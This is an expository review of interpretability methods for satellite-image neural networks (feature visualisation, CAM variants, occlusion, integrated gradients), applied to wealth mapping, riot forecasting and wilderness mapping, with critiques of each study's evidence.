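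The top-activating images also leave out most of what a filter responds to, since 25 images out of 8,000 held-out ones are only the top 0.3%. A filter might have an average activation of 1 on 25 images of roads and 0.5 on 2,000 images of river banks and field edges. The top images would all show roads, but roads would contribute only 25 to the filter's total activation, while river banks and field edges would contribute 1,000. A wealth estimate for an ordinary village depends on these moderate activations.

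The pictures of Xie and colleagues' four filters also cannot show whether the road filter raises the wealth estimate, lowers it or has no effect. The filters belong to the fifth convolutional layer, but the readout uses the 4,096 features, which later layers compute by combining many filters.

Sarmadi, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks*, call this kind of evidence anecdotal. They suspect that the filters might have looked much the same before the training on lights, when the network had seen only ImageNet photographs. Some of Xie and colleagues' own results make that plausible, because much of the useful information was available before that training. With features from the ImageNet network alone, a classifier correctly labelled 68.6% of household groups in Uganda as mostly poor or mostly not,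 and training on lights raised this to 71.6%. The training made more difference to the chance that a randomly chosen poor group gets a higher poverty score than a randomly chosen non-poor one, which rose from 0.69 to 0.76.

### Images that maximise predicted wealth

Feature visualisation avoids the search through real images by making an artificial one. A researcher picks a unit, meaning a filter or an output of the network, and starts from an image of random noise. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$, the program repeatedly applies

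$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x\, a(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x a(x)$ gives how fast the activation changes with each pixel's value, and $\eta$ is the step size. After many steps, the noise becomes a pattern that activates the unit strongly.

For the three-by-three road filter from the first section, with weights −1, 2, −1 in each row, the gradient equals the weights, so each step brightens the middle column and darkens the outer ones. With reflectance limited to between 0 and 1, the process ends with a pure white stripe on pure black and an activation of 6, compared with 1.2 for the pale road in the original example. The visualisation correctly shows that the filter detects vertical stripes, but no road looks like that, and the image doesn't show that a dry stream bed would activate the filter just as well as a road.

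Sarmadi and colleagues applied the method to the output that predicts wealth. Their network followed Jean and colleagues' approach but used a newer design and coarser images, with pixels 10 metres across. A ridge regression on 1,280 features predicted wealth at 608 survey sites in Tanzania with an R² of between 0.57 and 0.67, depending on the training data and the area around each site. Jean and colleagues had reached 0.57 for Tanzania with much sharper images and an earlier survey. Three runs, each starting from different random noise, all produced images with a texture like a street plan, with long straight lines, smaller curving ones, and dots that could be buildings. Sarmadi and colleagues say it is "not hard to imagine" a populated place, but caution that each run finds only a local maximum and that the method doesn't always give a meaningful image.

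They supported the evidence from the pictures with tests on altered satellite images. When they kept only details two to three pixels wide (20 to 30 metres) and greyed out the rest, the predictions were almost as accurate as before. When they cut single images into tiles and shuffled the tiles, accuracy began to fall once the tiles were smaller than about 100 metres. Shuffling individual pixels, which preserves the colours but destroys every shape, made the predictions poor. They concluded that the network's estimate depends on how many small details, such as roads and buildings, an image contains.

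The importance of small details is well supported, but the names given to them are less so, since a field boundary or a line of trees can also be 20 metres wide. Sarmadi and colleagues also refitted the ridge regression after every alteration, so the readout could switch to whatever information was left. The tests therefore don't show what the original readout used. Accuracy would hold up even if the original readout relied on large shapes, as long as the new one could manage with small details. To find out what a given readout uses, researchers have to keep its weights fixed.

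The same team asked 102 people with fieldwork experience in Africa to rate the wealth of the 608 sites on a five-level scale, from poorest to richest, using images with pixels about 0.6 metres across. By the published counts, the raters put 22% of the sites in the right fifth, compared with 20% expected from guessing and nearly half for the network. Part of that gap comes from the set-up. The network's predictions were sorted into five equal groups, but the raters were free to avoid the extremes, and they called only nine sites "richest". Correlation is less affected by this caution. Calculated from the same counts, the correlation between the assigned group and the true one is about 0.73 for the network and 0.31 for the raters. The network had other advantages, including training on survey results from other Tanzanian sites and a view of a square nearly seven kilometres across. Still, if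 experienced people find it this hard to judge wealth from above, an image that looks like a rich town to a person may not contain the cues that make the network accurate.

### Misleading visualisations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that a feature visualisation can be completely unrelated to what a unit does with real images. They took an image-recognition network with a unit that responds to feathers and added a small circuit to it. One part of the circuit distinguishes real photographs from the synthetic images produced during feature visualisation, with 99.5% accuracy. The circuit then passes on the feather unit's response if the input is a photograph, or the response of a unit that detects doughnuts if it is synthetic. The combined unit therefore recognises feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. With a variant of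 the circuit, they made visualisations show the Mona Lisa. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues' experiment on an unmodified network is more relevant to the wealth networks, which nobody tampered with. The researchers generated visualisations for the network's output units, such as the one for cats, fed them back into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those from real photographs. Through about the first two thirds of the layers, activations from a cat visualisation were no more similar to those from cat photographs than activations from photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Even an ordinary network, then, processes the artificial image differently from real photographs through most of its layers before giving it a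 high score.

They also proved a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Suppose two wealth models both give their highest score to a dense street grid and their lowest to bare sand. One might score a farming village at 0.1 and the other at 0.9, but their visualisations would be identical. In general, let $\Phi(f)$ contain the images that maximise and minimise $f$, along with its values there, and let $D$ be any rule for predicting the rest of $f$ from $\Phi(f)$. For every network $f$ there is another, $f'$, with the same $\Phi$, for which

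$$\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f'))\rVert_\infty \ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

The left side is the largest error over all possible images. The right side is the largest possible error from always guessing the midpoint, so in the worst case the visualisation does no better than that guess.

However, the theorem establishes only that a misleading twin exists for every network, not how often training produces one, so such cases may be rare. Geirhos and colleagues accept that feature visualisations are useful for exploration but object to using them as confirmation. They recommend combining them with real images that activate the unit, as earlier advocates of the method also advised, although they note that other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too. By that standard, Sarmadi and colleagues' street patterns are a reasonable source of a hypothesis. One could check it by feeding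 the patterns back into the wealth network and seeing whether the middle layers respond as they do to images of Dar es Salaam.

### Accuracy without meaningful features

Features can predict wealth well without representing anything meaningful. MOSAIKS, for example, uses features built from random patches of imagery. Rolf and colleagues applied it to eleven measures of development in Rwanda, Haiti and Nepal that other researchers had already predicted with a network trained on night lights. MOSAIKS matched that network in Rwanda and Haiti, and its R² averaged 0.08 lower in Nepal.

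Each MOSAIKS patch is three pixels wide, or about 12 metres on the ground in the American images, which is too small to contain a street plan. No particular patch matters much either, since 200 random features recovered 55% of the accuracy that all 8,192 achieved for income in the United States, and 89% for night-time lights. Each feature measures how closely an image resembles a known patch of another image, so its calculation is fully understood, but it doesn't correspond to anything with a name. Jean and colleagues' features may still be meaningful, but the MOSAIKS results mean that accuracy in Rwanda can't be used as evidence that they are.

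In *Poverty Mapping Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Babenko, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2017) trained a network directly on poverty rates in Mexico and compared its predictions with ordinary land-cover classes. Across 109 municipalities held back for validation, the network's predictions accounted for 47% of the variation and the land-cover classes for 49%. Together they accounted for 57%, so the network had learned something that the named classes missed. What it learned did not transfer well to municipalities outside the survey that supplied the training data, where the network's share fell to 15% and that of the land-cover classes to 23%.

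### Counting trucks instead

Ayush, Uzkent and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Interpretable Poverty Maps using Object Detection in Satellite Images*, used counts of named objects instead of unnamed features. Several of them had worked on the 2016 study, and in their experience policymakers were reluctant to trust predictions that nobody could explain. They trained an object detector on a public collection of about a million labelled objects in overhead images, then ran it on images with 30-centimetre pixels, covering a ten-kilometre square around each of 320 survey locations in Uganda. It found 768,404 objects. For each location they counted the objects in ten classes, including buildings, trucks, passenger vehicles and boats, and predicted household spending from those ten numbers.

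The best model had an r² of 0.539, compared with 0.41 for Jean and colleagues' method on the same task. Trucks were the most important object class. Accuracy fell more when Ayush and colleagues set the truck count to zero in the test data than when they did the same for any other class, and a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs also ranked trucks first. An official who doubts an estimate can count the trucks in the image, but can't check one of 4,096 neural-network features this way.

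The score is probably a little optimistic, because it is the highest of 32 combinations of features and models, all tested on the same 320 locations. It also comes from a large collection of decision trees, which can combine the counts in complicated ways. A plain linear model of the same ten counts, in which each truck adds a fixed amount to the prediction, reached only 0.311. Linear models did better with finer classes and with objects weighted by size, reaching up to 0.476, but they lost some of their simplicity. Naming the inputs explains only part of the prediction, because the rule that combines them is still hard to follow.

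The feature names are also less certain than they appear. The detector is another convolutional network, and its average precision for trucks is only 0.27, where 1 is perfect. On ten Ugandan images that the team labelled by hand, it found about 45% of the trucks and half of the buildings. The "trucks" feature counts whatever the detector labels as a truck. If some of those objects are containers or long metal roofs, they may also contribute to the prediction.

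Even a perfect count wouldn't explain why trucks predict spending. Places with many trucks also tend to have many cars and, as Ayush and colleagues point out, better roads. Setting the truck count to zero doesn't separate these explanations, because it creates places that don't exist, with a busy town's traffic but no trucks. Sarmadi and colleagues' network did well in Tanzania with pixels too coarse to show individual vehicles, so trucks can't be essential for predicting wealth in general. They also reviewed studies that start from named inputs and found that the input reported as most important depended on which ones the researchers had included. It was trucks in Uganda, but distance to the nearest urban area and night-time light in Bangladesh.

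### Wealth models since 2025

Coverage has expanded greatly since 2016. One successor to the night-lights method mapped wealth in 19,669 villages across 23 African countries, according to the review *Poverty Mapping* (2026). The newest models start from large general-purpose networks and need far less data for each new task.

Pettersson and Daoud (2025), in *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*, replaced the images with AlphaEarth embeddings. For each of about 16,600 survey locations in 25 African countries, they averaged the 64-dimensional embeddings within a 500-metre radius. A small network trained to predict a wealth index from these averages had an R² of 0.546. Adding information from nearby settlements raised this to 0.569, a difference smaller than the variation between test sets. The embeddings took up 45.6 megabytes, whereas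 the equivalent Sentinel-2 images would have taken up 51.5 gigabytes. The test surveys were excluded from training, but the training data often included other surveys from the same countries. The model tested on Kenya's 2022 survey, for instance, was trained partly on Kenya's 2020 survey.

Pettersson and Daoud do not analyse what the 64 dimensions contribute, although 64 should be easier to examine than 4,096. They do report that, to protect privacy, the surveyors shift the recorded position of almost every rural location by a random distance of up to five kilometres, with all distances equally likely. Only about one rural location in ten therefore lies within 500 metres of its recorded position, and in most rural cases the embedding describes land near the village rather than the village itself. Much of the model's accuracy there must come from properties that whole districts share, such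 as climate, farming and the distance to a city, so a feature can predict wealth in these data without recording anything about houses.

Tempov, which Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) present in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, is probably the most accurate of the recent models. It is a transformer trained on three million pairs of images, each pair showing one place in two seasons. It learns to give both images similar embeddings, so that a field turning from green to brown does not register as a change in wealth. A single model for 34 African countries reached an R² of 0.63. With full census data, Tempov also accounted for 69% of the variation in how much wealth changed over a decade in Malawi, and 46% in Mozambique, where several competing models did little better than chance.

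The evidence about its features has advanced much less. Zheng and colleagues reduced the embeddings of two example scenes to their first three principal components and displayed these as colours. Towns, roads and farmland stand out, which they say provides "an interpretable basis" for the predictions. But principal components capture whatever varies most in a scene, whether or not the prediction depends on it, and roads and towns also stand out in the original satellite image. Like the pictures from 2015, these also don't show the features that the wealth estimate uses directly. They must come from embeddings of small pieces of the image, because they show streets and fields, while the estimate uses only one embedding for the whole image.

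Tempov would be a good subject for ablation because its last step is a linear layer. Researchers could find a direction in the image-wide embedding that tracks road density, remove it without refitting the layer, and measure how much the wealth estimates change. The main difficulty is finding a direction that tracks roads rather than towns in general. The concept vectors that other researchers have fitted to models of income have the same problem.

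## Forecasting riots and mapping wilderness with heat maps

Researchers who cannot name a network's features can still estimate which parts of an image a prediction depends on and mark them on a heat map. If a network labels an image "airport", anyone can check whether the heat map marks the runway. Two groups of researchers, one forecasting riots and the other mapping wilderness, have used heat maps where no such check is available. Nobody has described what a riot-prone neighbourhood looks like from above, and wilderness is a legal and philosophical idea with no agreed appearance. Both groups hoped heat maps would help supply these descriptions.

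### How to compute a heat map

Each filter in the last convolutional layer of a network produces a small grid of activations. Class activation mapping, or CAM, works on networks that average each grid into one feature and then apply a linear readout. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of filter $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ is the number of cells and $w^c_k$ is the readout weight for class $c$, the class score (leaving out the constant) is

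$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The sum in the large brackets is the heat map's value in cell $(i,j)$. Suppose there are two filters and a two-by-two grid. One filter responds to open paved ground and has an activation of 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. The other responds to trees and has an activation of 2 in both right-hand cells and 0 elsewhere. If their weights for "riot" are 3 and −1, the heat map is 12 in the top left cell, −2 in each right-hand cell and 0 in the bottom left. The average of these four values is the class score, 2, so the map divides the score exactly among the cells.

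Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with more layers after the last convolution. It replaces the readout weights with gradients, which give the rate at which the class score changes with each activation:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The program runs the image through the network, averages the gradients for each filter, adds up the grids, weighted by those averages, and usually sets negative values to zero. In the example, the averages are 0.75 and −0.25, so the map is 3 in the top left and zero elsewhere. Gradients only describe the effect of small changes, so when a score is already close to its maximum, they can be near zero even for the part of the image that made it high.

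Score-CAM weights filters without using gradients. It enlarges each filter's grid to the size of the image, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the places where that filter was active stay visible. The network then classifies the dimmed image, and the higher the class score, the more weight the filter gets. Score-CAM then adds up the weighted grids of all the filters, removes negative values and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. This final rescaling gives every image a hottest spot with a value of 1, even if no single place in it matters much.

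Occlusion is the simplest method. The program covers each patch of the image in turn with a constant value and records how far the score falls. This measures an actual effect on the prediction, but the result depends on the size of the patch and on what fills it. Occlusion also misses duplicates, because if one stadium is enough to decide the class, covering one of two stadiums doesn't change the result.

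All three CAM methods use the coarse grid of a late layer. ResNet18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, halves the width of its grid five times, so each cell in the last layer stands for 32 by 32 pixels. With pixels of three to four metres, a cell is roughly 100 to 130 metres wide. A road ten metres wide fills about a tenth of a cell, but the heat map can only colour the whole cell. Software then enlarges and smooths the grid to fit the image, which makes the map look more precise than it is. Each cell's activation can also depend on pixels several hundred metres away, so the object responsible may lie outside the marked area. Researchers accept the blur because early layers, which have finer grids, respond mostly to edges and textures, as do many methods that compute gradients for single pixels.

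### Covering 1.6% of a city

Warnke and Runfola (2025), in *From Prediction to Explanation*, trained a ResNet18 to recognise places where riots or protests were about to occur. For each event in their sample from ACLED, a global database of conflicts and protests, they cut out a one-kilometre square around the neighbourhood from a satellite image taken 24 to 48 hours earlier. They paired it with a square from another urban part of the same satellite scene. The resulting 32,548 images cover 24 countries and show red, green and blue light, with pixels of three to four metres. The network classified 89.41% of the 6,490 test images correctly. Because both squares in a pair have the same date, the network predicts where unrest happens but not when.

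The researchers then computed a Score-CAM map for every test image, set all pixels with a value of 0.8 or more to zero, and ran the network again. The mask covered 1.6% of the average image, about the area of a square 126 metres on a side, which is close to the size of a single cell in the last layer's grid. Accuracy fell to 68.54%, and nearly all the new errors were on riot images.

| | Correct before masking | Correct after masking |
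|---|---|---|
| Riot images (3,245) | 2,903 | 1,607 |
| Non-riot images (3,245) | 2,900 | 2,841 |

Warnke and Runfola report that about half of the correctly classified riot images changed class; the net loss calculated from the counts was 45%. They infer that the network classifies an image as non-riot unless it detects something associated with riots, and that Score-CAM located it in about half the cases.

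The network missed half of all riot images partly because of how the researchers designed the test. They tried thresholds from 0 to 0.95 and chose 0.8 because it produced that miss rate. A lower threshold would have covered more of each image and changed more of the network's answers. The substantive result is that they had to cover only a small part of each image to cause this many misses.

Like any ablation, this one needs a comparison with random removals of the same size, which Warnke and Runfola do not report. Random masks might lower the riot score almost as much, because a flat patch of zeros looks unlike anything in a real city and could affect the score wherever it falls. Some images in the project also had blank areas where the satellite scene ended, and the published examples of these are non-riot images. If blank areas were more common in non-riot images, the network could have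 learned to treat any blank patch as evidence against a riot.

Repeated places make the result even harder to interpret. The project drew its 16,274 riot images from at most 1,089 neighbourhoods, an average of about 15 or more per neighbourhood, and all the images of a neighbourhood are centred on the same point. The researchers set aside a fifth of each country's images for testing, but they don't describe any step to keep images of the same neighbourhood in the same set. Most of the riot images in the test set therefore probably show a square kilometre that was also in the training set. The comparison squares came from random locations, so they would repeat less often.

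A network could do well on this test by recognising about a thousand places. Masking a landmark would then make the network reclassify many riot images as non-riot but would not change how it classifies non-riot images, which matches the pattern in the table. The team had earlier trained a network on only one riot image and one comparison image per neighbourhood, and its accuracy was about 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. That network had roughly a fifteenth as many training images, so memorised places may explain only part of the drop from 89%. The 65% result suggests that some of what the network learns applies to places it has not seen, but far less than an accuracy of 89% implies.

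### A similarity test that could not fail

Warnke and Runfola used a land-use map with seven classes (roads, open space, non-residential areas and four kinds of housing) to find out what the marked areas contained. They first analyzed whole images, using a linear regression on the share of each class, which accounted for 10% of the variation in the riot labels. The network's yes-or-no predictions account for about 62%, calculated as the squared correlation between the predictions and the labels. The network therefore uses information that a linear formula based on the seven shares does not capture.

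That advantage shrinks if the network partly relies on recognising places. An r² of 0.10 corresponds to an accuracy of about 63%, assuming the regression's scores follow bell curves of equal width for the two classes. This rough conversion puts the land-use shares close to the 65% that the network reached with one image per neighbourhood.

Next, the researchers compared the land use inside the marked areas with that of the whole image. If $O_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the image and $R_i$ its share in the marked area, the L1 distance between the two is

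$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{7} |O_i - R_i|.$$

Each set of shares adds up to 1, so $d$ cannot exceed 2, which it reaches only when the two sets have no class in common. Warnke and Runfola instead gave the maximum as 7, the number of classes. They used half of that, 3.5, as their benchmark and classed the marked areas as similar to the whole images because the average distance, 0.70, was lower. But every possible distance is below 3.5, so even an image consisting entirely of housing and a marked area consisting entirely of road would count as similar.

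The L2 test, which uses straight-line distance, has almost the same flaw, since its benchmark is 1.3 and the true maximum is 1.41. The third measure, cosine similarity, runs from 0 to 1 for shares like these, and its average of 0.79 was above the benchmark of 0.5. But there is no particular reason to treat 0.5 as the boundary between similar and different land use.

A distance of 0.70 means that 35% of the marked area, half the distance, would have to change class to match the rest of the image. Although that looks large, any small patch of a city may differ from the whole by as much. Suppose an image is 60% housing and 40% offices, in solid blocks. A small, randomly chosen patch that lands among the houses has a distance of 0.8, and one that lands among the offices has a distance of 1.2.

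A better test would compare the marked areas with random patches of the same size from the same images, one class at a time. If the marked areas averaged 20% open space and the random patches 8%, that would be a clue to what the network responds to. A single distance can't show this pattern because it doesn't identify which classes differ.

Warnke and Runfola conclude that the network learned visual patterns that conventional land-cover classes miss, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the areas of seven land-use classes do not account for the network's predictions. The missing information could lie in the arrangement of streets and buildings, in objects too small for the land-use map, or in places the network memorised. Errors in the map may also contribute, since its makers put its accuracy at 71% for the six classes other than roads.

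A later doctoral dissertation by one of the two researchers makes the idea of unmapped patterns less plausible. In *Using Deep Learning and XAI to Understand Global Conflict*, Warnke (2025) grouped the activations of the last convolutional layers and identified types of place, including open gathering spaces near stadiums, markets and religious sites. Ordinary city maps show all of these, so if these types are named correctly, the patterns were missing only from the seven classes.

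The names fit common sense about where crowds gather, but they need independent support. Warnke finds that the critical cues are typically 30 to 40 metres across, much smaller than a cell of ResNet18's last layer. Earlier Score-CAM maps from the project highlighted stadiums as the reason for classifying two scenes as *non*-riot, so identifying a stadium in a marked area doesn't show whether stadiums generally raise or lower the riot score.

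### Wilderness in two numbers per pixel

In *Jungle-Net*, Stomberg, Weber and colleagues (2021) addressed the coarse grid by changing the network itself. They wanted to learn what distinguishes wilderness in satellite images. In place of a definition, they used the International Union for Conservation of Nature's legal category "wilderness area", which depends on how people protect and manage the land. They collected about 5,300 Sentinel-2 images, each 2.56 kilometres across. Most of the wilderness was in Sweden, Finland and Estonia, and the counterexamples were from land around the protected areas and from cities such as Berlin and Vienna. They assigned whole geographic clusters of images to either training or testing, which limits the kind of memorising that may have helped the riot network.

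The network has two parts. The first is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it. It outputs two maps at the resolution of the original image, each with a number between −1 and 1 for every 10-metre pixel. The second part, a ResNet18, classifies the scene using only these maps, so all the information it uses must be contained in two numbers per pixel.

Each pixel has only two numbers, so it can be plotted as a point on a flat chart. When Stomberg and colleagues plotted the pixels of all correctly classified test images, the points clustered around a few spots. They fitted three bell-shaped distributions to the points and assigned each pixel to the most likely one. They named each group by looking at the ground it covered. To test a group, they set both numbers to zero for all its pixels in an image, ran the second part of the network again and recorded how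 the scores changed.

| Group | What it mostly covers | Main effect of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Water and man-made | Water, buildings, rock, sand | Non-wilderness images shift strongly towards wilderness |
| Forest | Forest and other tall vegetation | Non-wilderness images shift strongly towards wilderness |
| Wasteland | Rough open ground, and fields in non-wilderness images | Wilderness images shift slightly towards non-wilderness |

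Stomberg and colleagues concluded that the absence of certain things, especially human structures, characterises wilderness better than the presence of others. That makes sense for streets and buildings, but less sense for forest, which covers much of the protected land in northern Europe.

This occlusion test is more informative than the riot study's mask because it removes one kind of ground at a time and follows its boundaries. However, the researchers chose three groups, rather than two or four, because three gave the most interpretable and sensitive result, and they made that choice on the same test images they then used to demonstrate sensitivity. They did not compare each group with a random set of pixels covering the same area, so part of the effect could come from how much of the image a group fills. Zero is the midpoint of the scale from −1 to 1, so setting a lake to zero may make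 it resemble another kind of ground instead of removing it.

The network was also only moderately accurate. It classified 848 of 1,082 test images correctly, or 78%, while labeling every image "non-wilderness" would have scored 68%. Stomberg and colleagues point out that some of the apparently misclassified images may show real wilderness without legal protection. But their analysis left out every misclassified image, and so excluded the cases where the network's label differed from the legal category.

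### Consistent maps of human influence

The team next studied Norway, Sweden and Finland. *Exploring Wilderness Using Explainable Machine Learning in Satellite Imagery* (2022) replaced the three named groups with a map from activations to sensitivities, so that a program could colour every pixel by its estimated effect on the classification. Stomberg, Leonhardt and colleagues (2023) developed this into a general method in *Recognizing protected and anthropogenic patterns in landscapes using interpretable machine learning*, using 7,003 images of strictly protected areas and national parks and 16,916 of "anthropogenic" areas (land shaped by people).

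The new network has three numbers per pixel in its full-resolution layer and a much smaller second part. During training, the researchers pasted strips of one image onto another and had the network estimate the protected share, from 0 to 1, so that small changes in an image would affect the output. It misclassified four of 2,404 ordinary test images. The task was probably easier than in 2021, because the anthropogenic areas were drawn around towns and farmland, while many of the earlier counterexamples lay just outside a wilderness boundary.

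Heat maps of single images can give the same kind of forest a high value in one image and a low one in the next, depending on what surrounds it. To address this inconsistency, Stomberg and colleagues used a procedure they call harmonisation. They treated each pixel's three numbers as a point in a cube and divided the cube into 8,000 small boxes. They computed Grad-CAM values at the full-resolution layer for all the training images, keeping the negative values, which here indicate human influence. Then they averaged the values in each box, first within each image and then across images.

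The result is a lookup table. If pixels with activations near (0.8, −0.3, 0.1) have a strongly positive average in the training images, every such pixel in a new image gets that average as its value. The program leaves a new pixel grey if it falls in a region of the cube with almost no training data. This is a useful precaution because the table has little basis for assigning a value there.

Stomberg and colleagues built similar tables from ordinary occlusion and from a version that sets to zero all the pixels in one small box at a time. Before averaging, occlusion gave noisier results than the other two methods, because a square patch often covers several kinds of ground. After averaging, all three methods gave similar maps, which the researchers treat as a reason for more trust. The agreement does rule out some artifacts of individual methods, but averaging tends to reduce disagreement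 anyway. All three methods also probe the same layer of the same network, so they can agree even when the network is wrong about the ground.

To interpret the maps, the team compared them with CORINE, a European land-cover map. Urban areas and arable land had almost entirely negative values, and wetlands and sparsely vegetated ground had almost entirely positive ones. Forest and shrubland had both, and lakes were close to zero. Part of this match is circular, because the researchers had selected the anthropogenic areas by looking for towns and farmland on the same CORINE map. Arable land therefore made up 26.4% of the anthropogenic images and 0.0% of the protected ones, so its negative values mainly confirm that the network learned the selection rule.

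The neutral value for lakes differs from the 2021 result, in which the network grouped water with buildings and linked the whole group to non-wilderness. The buildings may have accounted for most of that effect, but the changes in data and network design could also explain the difference. When Stomberg and colleagues replaced the small second part of their new network with a ResNet18, as in Jungle-Net, positive and negative values became much more mixed among pixels with similar activations. A group of similar pixels in such a network may not have one consistent effect, which is another reason to be careful with the three groups from 2021.

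Forests are better evidence that the method can find something beyond the selection rule, because they are common in both classes (34.6% of the protected land and 50.8% of the anthropogenic land). Forest around a remote power plant in Sweden had positive values. Forest in a forestry region of Finland had negative values, and a close look at the satellite image shows that the trees there stand in rows. In the Norwegian municipality of Alvdal, the area with negative values grew considerably between 2017 and 2020, when a separate map of tree loss also shows heavy felling. These are selected examples, but the tree-loss map was not used to choose the training areas, so the match in Alvdal is not circular.

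Wetlands had positive values almost everywhere, but so did some brown fields in Finland where companies extract peat, which a person would consider industrial sites. The network apparently responded to their resemblance to natural wetland. Harmonisation makes such an error consistent because it gives similar pixels the same value wherever they occur.

Some blur remained in the sharper layer too. Several small clearings merged into one large negative area, and some roads spread into their surroundings. Other roads and most power lines did not appear at all. The layer has one set of numbers for each 10-metre pixel, but the U-Net computes them from a much wider neighbourhood, so a value may reflect something outside the pixel where it appears.

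Stomberg's doctoral thesis, *Improving Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications to Land Cover Mapping* (2026), extends this work. It compares heat-map methods across several convolutional designs and layers, and finds that harmonisation significantly reduces the differences between them. It also maps naturalness across all of Fennoscandia, including changes from 2018 to 2024. A conservation agency could use such maps to choose which places to inspect first. It would still need field visits to establish whether a change on the map is a change in human influence, because different methods can agree and still mark a peat works as wild.

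## Heat maps tested against known answers

A heat map can mislead because the network misclassified the land or because the map misrepresents how the network reached its answer. When Stomberg and colleagues' maps marked Finnish peat works as wild, the network was probably at fault and the maps described it accurately. The second kind of error is worse, because it gives researchers a false account of the network. They can't tell the two apart by looking at a map, so they have built tests in which they know beforehand what a correct map contains. They have also ranked heat-map methods on real land-cover scenes, where the correct map is unknown.

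### Gradients and baselines

Grad-CAM and similar methods work on the coarse grid of a late layer. Another family of methods gives a value to every pixel in every band. The simplest is the gradient map. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for an image and $x_i$ is the value of one pixel in one band, the map holds

$$G_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures the score's sensitivity to that input. Attribution is a different quantity, the share of the score that each input accounts for, and the simplest estimate of it is input times gradient, $x_i G_i$.

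A simple water detector might score each pixel as 5 − 10 × NIR, where NIR is near-infrared reflectance, which is low for water and higher for most land. A water pixel with an NIR of 0.02 scores 4.8. The gradient is −10 for every pixel, so a gradient map cannot distinguish a lake from its shore. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives −0.2 for the water pixel, which makes its darkness appear to count slightly against calling it water. The sign looks wrong because the calculation implicitly compares the pixel with a completely black one, which would score 5.

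Integrated gradients makes the comparison explicit. The researcher chooses a baseline image $b$, and the attribution is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, a program moves in small steps from the baseline to the real image, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in the input. For the water pixel, the gradient is −10 throughout. The attribution is (0.02 − 0) × −10 = −0.2 against a black baseline and (0.02 − 0.30) × −10 = +2.8 against a typical land value of 0.30. Both are correct, because attributions always add up to the score minus the baseline's score. The pixel scores 4.8, which is 0.2 below the black baseline's score of 5 and 2.8 above the land baseline's score of 2. The land baseline is the right one for explaining why the detector called this pixel water rather than land.

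Averaging the gradient matters when a score levels off. Suppose a vegetation score is 5 × NIR up to a reflectance of 0.2 and stays at 1 above that. At 0.4 the gradient is zero, so input times gradient is also zero, even though near-infrared light accounts for the whole score. Along the path from black (zero reflectance) to 0.4, the gradient is 5 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 2.5, so integrated gradients gives 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.

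Researchers can also choose a baseline without noticing, because they often standardise each band by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the mean NIR is 0.30, a zero in the standardised data represents an NIR of 0.30. Input times gradient for the same water pixel then changes from −0.2 to +2.8, although the predictions stay the same.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed how the choice of baseline changes a whole heat map. They trained a network on climate simulations to estimate the underlying global temperature from a map of one year's temperatures, then explained its estimate of 15.4°C for 2022. With an all-zero map as the baseline, most of the estimate was attributed to the broad belt between 55° south and 55° north. With the average map for 1850–1880, for which the network estimated 14.1°C, the extra 1.3 degrees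 were attributed mostly to mid-latitude regions such as the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the northern Pacific. With a 2070–2100 baseline, most of the globe had negative values. A second attribution method gave almost identical maps whenever it used the same baseline. Anyone who compares two methods with different baselines may therefore mistake the effect of the baselines for a difference between the methods.

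### Data with a built-in answer

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, made data whose correct attribution follows from the way they built it. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid cells holding the departure from normal, and copied the correlations between cells from real monthly observations. They then calculated an output for each map as a sum of separate local effects:

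$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each $C_i$ is a piecewise linear function with five break points that equals zero at normal temperature. The whole function is nonlinear, but no cell's effect depends on any other cell, so cell $i$ contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$ relative to a map of normal temperatures. A network with six hidden layers learned the function with an R² slightly above 0.99, while a linear regression reached 0.65.

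The team correlated each method's heat maps with the true contributions on 100,000 test maps. The average correlation was about 0.8 for input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion of one cell at a time, but almost zero for the plain gradient. The plain gradient scored low because it measures sensitivity, while the benchmark tests attribution, meaning how much each cell contributed to the output. If the output rises by 0.5 for each degree of warming in a cell, the gradient there is 0.5 in every map, but the cell contributes +1 when it is two degrees warmer than normal and −1 when it is two degrees colder.

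The performance of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) depended on the rule used. LRP passes the network's output back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it in proportion to their contributions. The standard rule did as well as input times gradient, which is mathematically equivalent to it in ReLU networks. A popular variant that counts only positive contributions gave every cell the same sign as the prediction. In one example, it showed the whole Atlantic raising the output when the Atlantic had lowered it.

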